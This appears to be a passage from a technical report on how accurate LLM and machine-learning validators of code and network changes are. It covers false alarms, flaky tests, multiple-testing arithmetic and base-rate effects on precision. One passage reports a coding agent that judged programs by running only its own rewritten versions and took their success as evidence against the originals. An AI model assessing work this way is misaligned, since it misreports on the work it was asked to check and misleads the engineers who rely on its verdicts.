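Mahmud also tried asking three of the models for five answers each and taking the majority verdict. Accuracy did not rise for any of them and fell by up to 1.3 points. Each model's five answers all agreed for 93% to 94% of the modules. The models were repeating their mistakes, so voting did not correct them. A vote among three different models did better but only matched the best single model.

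The result may not carry over to validators that collect their own evidence. Aether's verdicts on the same candidate often differed between runs, which leaves more room for a vote to change the outcome. If the runs are independent, a majority vote reduces errors that occur in fewer than half of them and makes errors that occur in more than half more frequent. For example, if a validator flags a valid candidate in 61% of runs, as Aether did in two scenarios, the majority of five runs will flag it 70% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the same vote would cut false alarms to 6%.

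### Correct flags with false reasons

Mahmud also checked whether the models had flagged buggy modules for the right reasons by examining the explanations for all 1,309 correct flags. Two LLMs compared each explanation with the known defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed every explanation that the LLMs had judged false.

The explanation identified the real defect in 94% of cases. The LLM judges classed 50 explanations as false claims, and the human check confirmed 48 of them. Most of the other explanations that missed the defect were too vague to be useful. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but their explanations cited a legal way of driving an output instead of the reset.

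The problem was worst for Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. It would therefore have helped someone find the bug far less often than it flagged a buggy module. For the best models, the difference between the two rates was negligible.

The detection rate also depends on where the bugs come from. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared genuine LLM mistakes with bugs that a program had planted by changing a single operator or value. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 genuine bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Planted bugs are probably easier to catch because each is a single visible oddity, while an LLM's own mistake is part of code that looks right throughout. Tests with planted faults can therefore make a validator look safer than it is, although the false alarm rate was almost the same in both tests, at 22% and 21%. The Aether trial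 also used synthetic faults, but they involved whole configurations rather than single symbols, so it is unclear whether they were easier to catch than real ones.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations increased false alarms, even though reasoning can reduce them. The difference is that their most demanding prompt asks for the verdict first. The model must say whether the code meets the requirement, and only if the answer is no must it explain the problem and then correct the code. The explanation comes too late to inform the verdict, but the request for an explanation and a fix is already in the prompt when the model answers. Mahmud got a similar result when testing the tracing instruction with the verdict still first. The false alarm rate rose from 59% to 61% for GPT-4.1 and from 54% to 59% for GPT-4.1 mini.

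It is unclear why asking for a fix makes a model stricter. One plausible reason is that the request implies something needs fixing, and models tend to accept a request's premise. The effect was also not uniform. When Jin and Chen asked only for an explanation, Mistral Small 3.1 raised fewer false alarms on all three benchmarks. It became stricter than before only when the prompt also asked for a fix.

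Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the same prompts and six newer models, and reported the results in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* Farrag first checked the three benchmarks and found serious errors. The tests supplied for MBPP, the largest, defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so one defective "correct" program could count against a model several times.

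Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed stronger tests and added some in Java, for a final set of 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. The average false alarm rate rose from 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict to 16.0% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Comparing each model's two verdicts on the same program gives a rise of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). All six models became stricter, and they missed about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

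Farrag then looked more closely at the supposedly correct programs that models had rejected. Many of the objections were justified. Although they had passed the stronger tests, 79 of the 424 programs failed on inputs that their requirements allowed. With those programs excluded and a few other corrections made, the false alarm rate was 3.7% for a bare verdict and 5.9% for the longer prompt.

| Study and labels | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with explanation and fix |
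|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after further correction | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The correction does not change the direction of Jin and Chen's finding. In every row, the longer prompt produces between 1.4 and 1.6 times as many false alarms as the short one. But the practical effect is much smaller. Among 1,000 valid programs, the original figures imply 188 additional false alarms, while Farrag's imply 54 on the audited labels and 22 after further correction.

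Label errors explain only part of the difference. The first two rows of the table use the same programs and scoring, yet Farrag's models raised only about a third as many false alarms. The models, their settings and how Farrag accessed them all differed from the original study, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models alone. Label errors also can't account for GPT-4o's 88% false alarm rate on MBPP in the original study, because the eight MBPP programs that failed the stronger tests made up only 46 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

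The corrected rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, and undiscovered defects may remain among the accepted ones. The rates also depend on what counts as a fault. If programs that fail only at extreme numerical values count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

When any validator is tested, a measured false alarm may be a real fault that the test's designers overlooked. Farrag confirmed 39 defects in one round of checking, and a model that had rejected the program had already identified 29 of them. The candidates counted as valid in a network trial could contain such faults too.

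The longer prompt also produces useful fixes and explanations. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the available tests in 93% of cases, and LLM judges found that the explanation identified the planted defect in more than 99%. Somebody who has to act on a flag may well accept a few more false alarms in exchange for a fix and an explanation, but these don't help an automated pipeline that uses only the verdict.

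### Model, prompt or evidence

Most LLM validators lean toward over-flagging, but these results suggest that they don't have to. In Mahmud's test, which had equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, the 12 models together raised 325 false alarms and missed 59 bugs. The size of the imbalance depends heavily on the model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had more misses (four) than false alarms (two).

Stronger models also seem less sensitive to the prompt. In Farrag's audited test, asking for explanations and fixes raised the false alarm rate by 7.8 percentage points for Haiku but only 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. With the longer prompt, Haiku flagged 19% of the programs labelled correct and Opus flagged 4%. Haiku had flagged only 2% of Mahmud's correct modules, so a low false alarm rate on one kind of task does not guarantee a low rate on another.

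More evidence does not always help. Farrag gave the models the results of running the examples in each requirement. This lowered the false alarm rate by 1.5 points on the audited labels but made no clear difference on the corrected ones. Capable models can often work out such results from the code, so providing them may have added little.

Access to tools may not help if the agent tests the wrong thing. Farrag tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to execute code. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also flagged 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). It executed commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, all of which ended in rejection, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. A network validator would make the same mistake if it tested its own improved configuration on the digital twin and took that configuration's success as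 evidence against the engineer's.

All of these reviews concerned short pieces of code, with the complete requirement in the prompt. A network validator also has to work out the network's current state, often from incomplete data. Better models and prompts will probably reduce invented requirements and misapplied rules there too, but they can't establish whether border1 already has a permission if the map contains no filter data for it. In that case the validator needs the missing data, or at least the option of returning an inconclusive verdict.

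## How a broad test plan adds false alarms

A validator runs a plan of tests, and Aether flags a change if any of them fails. The rule makes sense, because a change that breaks any requirement in the plan should not go live. But every extra test is another one that could fail even though the change is sound.

### The arithmetic of the any-failure rule

Suppose a plan has *n* tests, each fails on a valid change with probability *a*, and the failures are independent. A valid change passes only if all *n* tests pass, so

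false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

If a validator runs twelve tests and each wrongly fails 5% of valid changes, it flags 46% of valid changes. With thirty such tests, it flags 79%. Ten tests with an error rate of about 7% each would reproduce the 53% false alarm rate derived from Aether's synthetic trial, though this is only an illustration because the number of tests varies between runs.

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) derive the same formula and show that 100 tests at 5% almost guarantee at least one false result. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each of twelve tests could fail wrongly only about 0.4% of the time. A statistician can reach that rate by requiring stronger evidence before calling a result positive,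 but will then miss more real effects. A check of whether a route exists has no threshold to adjust, so the test itself has to become more reliable.

Tests written by AI can have fairly low error rates. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, had LLMs write tests for existing code and then ran them on proposed changes to that code. Depending on the method, between 0.8% and 2.0% of the tests failed. If nearly all of those failures were spurious and independent, a plan of twelve such tests would flag between 9% and 22% of valid changes. Each of Meta's tests first had to pass on the old code, which weeds out broken tests. A network validator can't filter all its tests this way, because a test for a new connection should fail before the change.

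The tests in a plan are rarely equally reliable, and one bad test can cause most of the false alarms. Eleven tests that each wrongly fail 1% of valid changes, plus one that wrongly fails 40%, also flag 46% of valid changes. Repairing the bad test would cut that to about 11%, whereas removing one of the good ones would barely lower it. An operator therefore needs the failure rate of each test on changes known to be valid, as well as the rate for the whole plan.

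### When failures come together

The formula assumes that spurious failures are independent, but in practice, tests share tools and data. If Aether's map has no filter rules for border1, every test that queries those rules may fail at once.

*Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) measured such shared failures in ordinary software. It used records of 10,000 test-suite runs for each of 24 Java projects to find flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Of the 810 flaky tests found, 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, averaging 13.5 tests each. Network faults contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unstable external services or libraries to 14. In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000, each time because a server had refused the connection.

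If each test keeps the same error rate, the validator flags fewer valid changes when spurious failures cluster on the same changes. With twelve tests that each have a 5% false-failure rate, it flags 5% of valid changes if the tests always fail together and 60% if no two ever fail on the same change.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates false rejection rates for partly correlated tests. The paper concerns the release of machine learning models, but its worked example also has twelve tests that each fail wrongly 5% of the time. When a model must pass all twelve, the gate rejects 46% of good models if the tests are independent, 38% at a correlation of 0.2, and 31% at 0.4.

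Correlation also lets more faults through. In Pollanen's example, every test can detect the flaw but misses it 30% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, fewer than one flawed model in 1,000 passes all twelve tests. At 0.4, about nine in 1,000 do, because when one test misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too. Correlation slows the growth in false alarms, but Pollanen proved that at any correlation below 1, the share of good models that pass every test still falls towards zero as the suite grows.

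### Spurious failures inflate detection

Faulty changes also trigger spurious failures, and these count as detections. Suppose that only one of the twelve tests can detect a particular fault, and that it does so 70% of the time. The other eleven know nothing about the fault but still fail wrongly 5% of the time. The validator flags the faulty change with probability

1 − 0.30 × 0.95^11 = 83%.

The extra thirteen points come from runs where the relevant test passed and some other test failed by accident. If an approver correctly dismisses those failures, effective detection falls back to 70%.

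A plan in which no test could detect the fault would still flag 46% of faulty changes, and the same share of valid ones. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Adding tests improves a plan when they cover faults that the others can't detect. Otherwise they raise the detection rate without making the validator any better at telling faulty changes from valid ones.

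### Requiring two failures

Flagging a change only when at least two tests fail reduces false alarms, but it also reduces detection. In the twelve-test example, the false alarm rate falls from 46% to 12% and the detection rate falls from 83% to 33%.

Detection falls so far because only one test can detect the fault. When that test fails, the validator raises a flag only if another test also fails by accident. If the other eleven tests were perfectly reliable, the validator would never flag this fault.

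The two-failure rule makes the validator less strict and also worse at separating faulty changes from valid ones. In the signal detection model, *d*, which measures this separation, falls from about 1.05 to 0.75. The rule discards information because it treats a failed reachability test and a failed check of an unrelated setting as two votes on the same question. If a change must both admit the partner and leave other customers' traffic alone, success on one requirement can't make up for failure on the other. Pollanen has the same reservation about rules that tolerate some failures, and would put each mandatory requirement in a separate check that the candidate must pass.

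### Voting on a single requirement

Voting works better when several tests check the same requirement. In an industrial safety system where either of two switches can shut down the plant, one stuck switch can't prevent a shutdown, but Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) notes that spurious shutdowns happen twice as often. If there are three switches and two must agree, the system can tolerate either one stuck switch or one that trips for no reason, as Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* explains.

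The same rule can apply to the test plan. In this example, each of the twelve requirements has three independent tests. Each test fails 5% of the time when its requirement is met and 70% of the time when it is breached. The validator treats a requirement as breached if at least two of its three tests fail, and flags the change if it finds any breach.

| Plan | Rule | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
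|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tests, one per requirement | Any test fails | 46% | 83% |
| 12 tests, one per requirement | Any two tests fail | 12% | 33% |
| 36 tests, three per requirement | Any test fails | 84% | over 99% |
| 36 tests, three per requirement | Two of three fail for any requirement | 8% | 80% |

The last two rows use the same tests. Under the any-failure rule, the additional tests nearly double the false alarm rate. Voting within each requirement cuts that rate to 8% and lowers detection by only three points.

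The gain depends on the three tests being independent. Three differently worded queries to the same incomplete map are close to one test run three times. If one-fifth of each test's spurious failures came from a cause that affected all three tests of a requirement, the false alarm rate in the last row would be 16%. Engineers of nuclear control systems call failures with a shared cause common cause failures. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) points out that they bypass redundancy, and that diverse components reduce but never eliminate them. Diverse tests of a network requirement might include a Batfish calculation, a query of the map and, once Aether's twin supports it, a test on an emulated router.

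### Coverage and redundancy in Aether's plans

For the two replayed incidents, Auge and colleagues also compared the generated test plans with lists of requirements that network experts had drawn up.

| Measure | Meaning | IS-IS loop | SRv6 blackhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the experts' requirements that at least one test checks | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Efficiency | Share of generated tests that relate to a valid requirement | 98.3% | 95.7% |
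| Redundancy | Share of relevant tests beyond one per covered requirement | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged candidates that were faulty | 57% | 90% |

The high efficiency means that the planner rarely invented requirements. It missed requirements somewhat more often, leaving out the end-to-end connectivity check in 25% of the IS-IS runs and the check that routers no longer announced certain routes in 11% of the SRv6 runs.

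Auge and colleagues write that redundancy makes the system more robust, because a second test may catch a fault that the first one misses, but also makes precision harder to achieve. We would expect this arithmetically under the any-failure rule. Yet in the two incidents, the plan with far more redundancy had much higher precision. These incidents can't settle whether redundancy lowers precision, because they also differed in the protocol, the fault and the queries that the tests needed.

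The figures suggest that plan length mattered less here than the quality of the tests. Auge and colleagues name three requirements for the IS-IS incident: end-to-end connectivity, correct metric settings and active redistribution. If those were the full list, omitting one in a quarter of runs would give 91.7% coverage. The other figures then imply about three tests per run, and the same reasoning gives about four for the SRv6 plans.

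The IS-IS plan had only three tests, too few for breadth to explain the 75% false alarm rate derived earlier for that incident. If the tests were independent and equally reliable, each would have to fail wrongly in more than a third of runs to produce that rate. The same calculation gives about 3% for the SRv6 plans, which had a false alarm rate of 11%. Both estimates assume equal numbers of valid and faulty runs. Repairing the IS-IS plan's queries would have helped far more than shortening the plan. Breadth may matter more in the synthetic scenarios, where Auge and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to broad plans.

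The argument for robustness hardly applies to the IS-IS plans, where almost no requirement had a second test. In the SRv6 plans, much of the redundancy came from tests that checked different aspects of one property, such as the presence of the summary route and the absence of the specific routes. Both conditions have to hold, so a voting rule that let a pass on one test override a failure on the other could hide a fault.

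### Flaky tests in large software organisations

Software companies have run large test suites under the any-failure rule for years, and flaky tests are a familiar problem. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reported that about 9% of commits to its main codebase had at least one failed build because of a flaky test. Even very reliable tests cause regular false alarms in a large suite. If each commit triggered 1,000 independent tests, each test would have to fail wrongly only about once in 10,000 runs to produce a 9% rate.

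Broader tests also tend to be flakier. At Google, 0.5% of small tests were flaky in one week, compared with 14% of large ones. This matters for change validation because many of the most useful network tests, such as testing an end-to-end connection across several devices, depend on many components.

More recent figures show that the problem persists. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 29,911 builds in OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform, that first failed and then succeeded on exactly the same code. Each added 0.93 hours of build time on average, or 1,156 days in total. At the software company Atlassian, flaky tests have accounted for up to 21% of failures in the main build of one large codebase. In another, reruns waste more than 150,000 developer hours a year, according to Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness*.

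Atlassian's tool reruns a failing test within the same build. If the test then passes, the tool records it as flaky and can quarantine it, so that it still runs but no longer blocks builds. The owning team gets a ticket with a deadline for fixing the test. Until a quarantined test is fixed, builds lack whatever protection it gave.

Rerunning a test until it passes is risky when the fault itself is intermittent. One OpenStack maintainer told Xiao and colleagues that such bugs had entered the code because people "kept blindly rechecking until they got lucky". A general connectivity test would miss the SRv6 blackhole about half the time. If each attempt took a random path and one pass was enough, a single retry would raise the chance of approving the faulty change to 75%, and three retries would raise it to 94%.

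Aether's inconsistent verdicts on the same configuration are also flaky by the usual definition, but one likely cause is different. The LLM may choose a different query each time.

### Sorting several failures on one change

A flag from a broad plan may contain several failed tests, and someone has to work out which ones matter. Suppose four of the twelve tests on the customer-records change fail. Three queried the map for filter rules on border1, but the map holds no filter data for that device. The fourth, a Batfish test, shows that the partner can't reach the server on port 8443, because the candidate contains a wrong netmask. The four failures have two causes, and only the wrong netmask is a real fault.

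A reviewer who starts at the top finds three false alarms with the same explanation and may easily assume that it covers the fourth failure too. Real failures and false alarms often appear together in the twelve-test example, where only one test is relevant. Of the faulty changes that the validator flags, 48% show only the real failure, 36% show the real failure and at least one false alarm, and 16% show only false alarms. Finding one false alarm therefore doesn't justify dismissing the flag.

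The number of failed tests is also a poor guide to whether a flagged change is faulty. Exactly one test failed in 74% of flagged valid changes and 60% of flagged faulty ones. For each failure, the reviewer has to check whether the requirement is genuine, whether the test had the data it needed, and whether the change caused the result. Grouping failed tests that used the same tool or data source saves some of this work, if the reviewer confirms the shared cause for every test in the group.

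A failure can also be real and repeatable but unrelated to the change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these failures from flaky ones. In a network, for example, the backup path may have been broken before the engineer made the change. Rerunning the test won't clear the failure, but running it on the network without the change will show that the fault was already there. The change may still be unsafe, though. If it takes the main path out of service while the backup path is broken, it will cause an outage.

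The wording of the report affects how quickly a person can do this sorting. At Meta, Becker and colleagues sent engineers 41 alerts about possible bugs, of which 8 proved real. They described how the program's behaviour had changed and asked whether the engineer had intended it, without showing any test code at first. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. A network validator could report that the server could reach the partner before the change but no longer can, and ask whether that is intended. The question works well for a simple before-and-after difference, but it is much harder to answer when the change is a reordering somewhere in a large data structure. Becker and colleagues expect engineers to take orders of magnitude longer to dismiss a false alarm of that kind.

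## Why precision falls when faulty changes are rare

Most of the tests described so far contained as many faulty changes as valid ones. In a live queue almost every change is valid, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false flags, while the few faulty changes can produce only a few correct flags. A validator with a precision of 90% in a balanced test can drop to 18% in use, even if it judges each change as before.

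### The base-rate formula

Suppose an operator submits *N* changes and a share *b* of them is faulty. With a detection rate *D* and a false alarm rate *F*, the validator raises *DbN* correct flags and *F*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so *N* cancels out:

*P* = *Db* / (*Db* + *F*(1 − *b*)).

This formula applies to any detector, and when half of the changes are faulty, it reduces to the one used earlier for Aether. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for testing software that recognises fraudulent websites, includes the same formula and points out that, for a fixed model, *D* and *F* don't depend on the base rate, but precision always falls as the base rate falls.

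The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = (*D* / *F*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a change is faulty by *D*/*F*. This ratio helps compare validators whose test sets had different shares of faulty changes. For half of all flags to be correct, *F* must equal *Db*/(1 − *b*), which is roughly the base rate for a good validator. If 2% of changes are faulty and a good validator flags 2% of the valid ones, about half of its flags will be wrong.

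*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how the rarity of intrusions lowers the precision of software that looks for them in computer logs. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of about two-thirds. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, precision falls to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a detector more than the detection rate does.

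### One thousand changes at ING's base rate

Faulty changes are more common than intrusions but still rare enough to cause the same problem. At ING's base rate of 2.4%, a queue of 1,000 changes contains 24 faulty and 976 valid ones. The table applies three pairs of error rates to that queue. Two come from the Aether trial, with false alarm rates derived from the published precision. The third comes from Mahmud's test on hardware code, where Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking was one of the two most accurate reviewers.

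| | Aether, synthetic scenarios | Aether, SRv6 incident | Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 94% | 100% | 97.4% |
| False alarm rate | 53% | 11% | 1.8% |
| Faulty changes flagged (of 24) | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Valid changes flagged (of 976) | 517 | 107 | 18 |
| All flags | 540 | 131 | 41 |
| Precision | 4% | 18% | 57% |
| Precision in the original test | 64% | 90% | 98% |

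The three validators catch nearly the same number of faulty changes, but the number of flags someone has to handle differs by a factor of 13. At the rates from Aether's synthetic scenarios, more than half of the queue would be on hold. Raising detection from 94% to 100% would increase precision only from 4.2% to 4.4%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase it to 8%.

A pass is still informative, even in the first column. Of the 460 changes that pass, only one or two would be faulty, or about 0.3%, compared with 2.4% of the whole queue.

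These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they use error rates measured on benchmarks, which may not hold in the field. Aether's scenarios concentrate on difficult changes, while a live queue also contains many routine ones, which may cause fewer false alarms. Faults in a live queue may also be harder to spot than those an expert prepared for a test. The base rate comes from a bank's IT changes, while the error rates come from network configurations and circuit designs. The calculation still shows that precision measured on a balanced test can't be carried over to a live queue, whatever the error rates there.

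### How rare faulty changes are

The base rate is uncertain. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of 91,000 changes ING made in the second half of 2022 caused a serious incident. The later ING study found a rate of 2.4% for the year from November 2022. In a 2021 article, IBM reported that 2.1% of 227,700 change records from seven months were problematic, but its definition was broader because it included changes that engineers had been unable to deploy.

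The rate of faulty changes also varies within one organisation. At ING in 2022, 0.6% of changes made on Thursdays caused incidents, compared with 1.7% on Saturdays, probably because teams save major system work for the weekend. On one Sunday in November, the share reached 13% because of a disaster recovery exercise. A validator with the error rates from the SRv6 incident would have a precision of about 5% on an average Thursday, 14% on a Saturday and 58% on the day of the exercise. An approver who had learned on weekdays to expect false alarms would be badly prepared for that Sunday, when more than half of the alarms would be correct.

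Part of the uncertainty comes from record-keeping. At ING, engineers link incidents to changes by hand, often under pressure to restore the service first, so many links are missing. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues also removed about 700 incorrect links, which pointed to changes that had fixed an incident instead of causing it. They then tried to recover missing links automatically with an IBM method that matches change and incident records by shared words. ING's engineers checked 37 of the proposed links and confirmed nine.

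### ING: precision close to the base rate

ING's later study is the largest of the three field evaluations discussed here, and its test set kept the bank's natural mix of changes. Kapel and colleagues trained three kinds of decision-tree model on eight months of changes, used the next two months to set the thresholds, and tested on the final two months, which contained about 30,000 changes. They then added data on each team's past performance to one model, LightGBM. The last column of the table shows precision divided by the 2.4% base rate.

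| Method | Precision | "Weighted recall" | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule-based score | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| HGBC | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| LightGBM | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| LightGBM with team data | 0.04 | 0.93 | 1.7 |

A validator with low precision can still be useful. If only one change in 1,000 were faulty, a change flagged with 5% precision would be 50 times as likely to be faulty as an average one. At ING, changes that XGBoost flagged were only about twice as likely as average to cause an incident, and those that LightGBM flagged without the team data were no more likely than average. These ratios are approximate because the published precision has only two decimal places and the exact base rate in the test months is unknown. The base rate may also differ for the version with team data, which covers only changes with a recorded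 product.

Missing links between incidents and changes probably don't explain the poor result. If engineers had linked only half of the incidents to the changes that caused them, the measured precision and base rate would both be half their true values. Their ratio would stay the same, provided that flagged and unflagged faulty changes were equally likely to have a link.

The figures for weighted recall look much better, but weighted recall is accuracy, not the detection rate. The formula shows how little the detection rate contributes to it:

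weighted recall = *bD* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*).

The first term covers the faulty changes the validator flags, and the second covers the valid changes it passes. The identity with accuracy also appears in the documentation for scikit-learn's *recall_score*, a widely used function that computes recall.

At a base rate of 2.4%, the detection rate can contribute at most 0.024 to this total, so a weighted recall of 0.91 is compatible with almost any detection rate. A validator would score 0.91 if it caught every faulty change and flagged 9.2% of the valid ones, or if it caught none and flagged 6.8% of the valid ones. A validator that never flagged anything would score 0.976, higher than every method in the table.

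Combining accuracy with precision gives a rough estimate of the missing detection rate. If the test months had the usual base rate, LightGBM without team data caught about 6% of the faulty changes and XGBoost about 20%. These estimates are doubtful and the actual rates are unknown, because the published results are inconsistent. Kapel and colleagues report a weighted F2 of 0.88 for the rule-based score. F2 combines precision and recall, giving recall more importance. Under their own definitions, a weighted recall of 0.56 limits the weighted F2 to about 0.64. They also gave extra weight to changes behind severe incidents, and it is unclear which figures this affected.

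Kapel and colleagues wanted to miss as few faulty changes as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so they set each threshold to maximise the weighted F2. But this measure weights each group by its size, which gives valid changes almost 98% of the weight, so it mainly rewards passing them. That may explain why the thresholds for HGBC and XGBoost were 99 and 98 on a scale of 0 to 100, so only the most suspicious changes were flagged. The measure also led the team to prefer LightGBM, although XGBoost had higher precision and a larger area under the ROC curve (0.71, compared with 0.67 for LightGBM without team data).

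Kapel and colleagues acknowledge the low precision and recommend using the scores to rank changes for closer review, not as yes-or-no verdicts. Ranking doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still depends on how well the score separates faulty changes from valid ones.

### SENTRY: a test set with too many faults

Arulpragasam and colleagues measured a precision of 55% for SENTRY on a test set in which 17% of changes were faulty. If its detection rate (63%) and false alarm rate (11%) stayed the same at ING's base rate, SENTRY would flag about 120 of every 1,000 changes. Of those flags, 15 would be correct, a precision of 13%.

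The bank's own base rate is probably far lower. SENTRY's dataset includes every change that caused a major incident between January 2021 and June 2026, only about 183 in all. Arulpragasam and colleagues don't give the total number of changes, but they write that financial institutions process hundreds of thousands a year. If the bank processed 200,000 a year, about 33 would be faulty. SENTRY would catch 21 of those and also flag more than 21,000 valid changes, so roughly one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

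That estimate may be too pessimistic. The changes with minor incidents that the team counted as valid probably look riskier than ordinary ones, so SENTRY's false alarm rate on the full queue could be well below 11%. But the rate would have to be far lower to restore the published precision of 55%. With 33 faulty changes in 200,000, that precision requires fewer than 20 false alarms a year.

ING linked about 4,000 changes to serious incidents in one year, while the Canadian bank counted about 183 in five and a half years. The difference probably comes more from how the banks classify incidents and link them to changes than from how carefully they make changes, so neither bank can safely use the other's base rate.

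The enriched test set may also have affected SENTRY's threshold for medium risk, which the team chose to make precision and detection as nearly equal as possible on that data. The two would no longer be nearly equal in the live queue, where detection might stay at 63% while precision fell to a small fraction of that.

Arulpragasam and colleagues emphasise that SENTRY catches about three times as many faulty changes as the bank's existing questionnaire, which catches about 20%. But they don't report how many valid changes the questionnaire flags, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from distinguishing faulty changes from valid ones more accurately and how much comes from flagging more changes.

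Enriched test sets are common in other fields too. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for inspecting power lines with drones, has a defect rate of 37.9%, ten to a hundred times the rate on real lines. Enrichment is a sensible way to measure detection when faults are scarce, but the resulting precision does not apply in the field until someone corrects it for the real fault rate.

### Prime Video: high precision at a realistic base rate

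The best published result for a validator on real changes comes from Amazon's streaming service. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator intended as an alternative to freezing all software releases during live sports events. An LLM, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measured properties of each code change, such as its structural complexity. A tree-based model, XGBoost, then combined these measurements with the results of ordinary style checkers to classify the change as risky or not. It reached a precision of 0.926 and a detection rate of 0.788.

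The test set contained 149 risky and 2,831 safe changes. The risky share, 5%, matches the team's estimate for production, so the mix of the test set does not explain this high precision. The implied false alarm rate is 0.33%, or about nine of the safe changes. In a queue of 1,000 changes with the same mix, the model would catch 39 of the 50 faulty ones and raise about three false alarms.

Kurup and colleagues also asked LLMs to judge the changes directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, received the code change, its description, the extracted measurements and six labelled examples. It caught almost the same share of risky changes as XGBoost but raised about 620 false alarms, compared with XGBoost's nine. The table includes this result and XGBoost's result on ApacheJIT, a public collection of changes to open-source projects. The team sampled ApacheJIT to contain the same proportion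 of faulty changes, 5%.

| Validator and data | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2.4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTRY, Royal Bank of Canada | 63% | 11% | 55% | 13% |
| XGBoost, Prime Video | 79% | 0.33% | 93% | 85% |
| XGBoost, ApacheJIT | 88% | 2.1% | 69% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prime Video | 78% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

The last column compares all four at the same base rate. SENTRY's published precision is more than three times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most of that advantage comes from its test set, and the two are much closer at the same base rate. Newer LLMs may do better, since Sonnet 4.5 had higher precision than Sonnet 3.7 on the Prime Video data (16% compared with 14%, both with examples) and caught more of the risky changes.

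XGBoost may well perform worse in practice. The team took its risky changes from the 40 software packages with the most incident-related code reviews, and kept only those it could confidently link to an incident. It does not explain how it chose the safe ones. If these came from different packages, the model could have learned to recognise the package instead of the risk. Some of the supposedly safe changes may also have been faulty, because not every faulty change at Prime Video leads to a formal incident report.

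Kurup and colleagues also disregarded dates when they split the data for testing. They repeatedly divided it into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth. Changes from the same incident could therefore have appeared in both training and test data, and the model could have learned from changes made after those it was tested on. In their discussion they attribute the same precision and detection rate to "held-out 2024 production data", but they also list an evaluation in date order as future work. The model was not yet in use, and they next planned to run it alongside live events without letting it affect any releases.

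Of the three evaluations, only ING's strictly trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, and its results were by far the weakest. The difference can't be attributed to timing alone, because Prime Video's model had access to the code, while ING's relied mainly on ticket descriptions and information about teams and machines. But a high precision figure still warrants caution until the validator has been tested on changes made after its training data ends.

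### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

A buyer or regulator cannot judge a validator from a single precision figure. They need the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, as Mahmud also recommends, preferably with the four counts behind them, as in SENTRY's results. Anyone can then use those counts to recalculate precision for a different base rate. A supplier that reports only accuracy or weighted recall has not disclosed how many faults its product misses.

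An operator should estimate the false alarm rate by running the validator on its own past valid changes, which are plentiful. Several thousand would give a quite accurate estimate. This matters most for good validators. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged two of 114 correct hardware modules, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 6.2% for its false alarm rate. At ING's base rate, precision could then be anywhere from 28% to 83%, even if the detection rate were known exactly.

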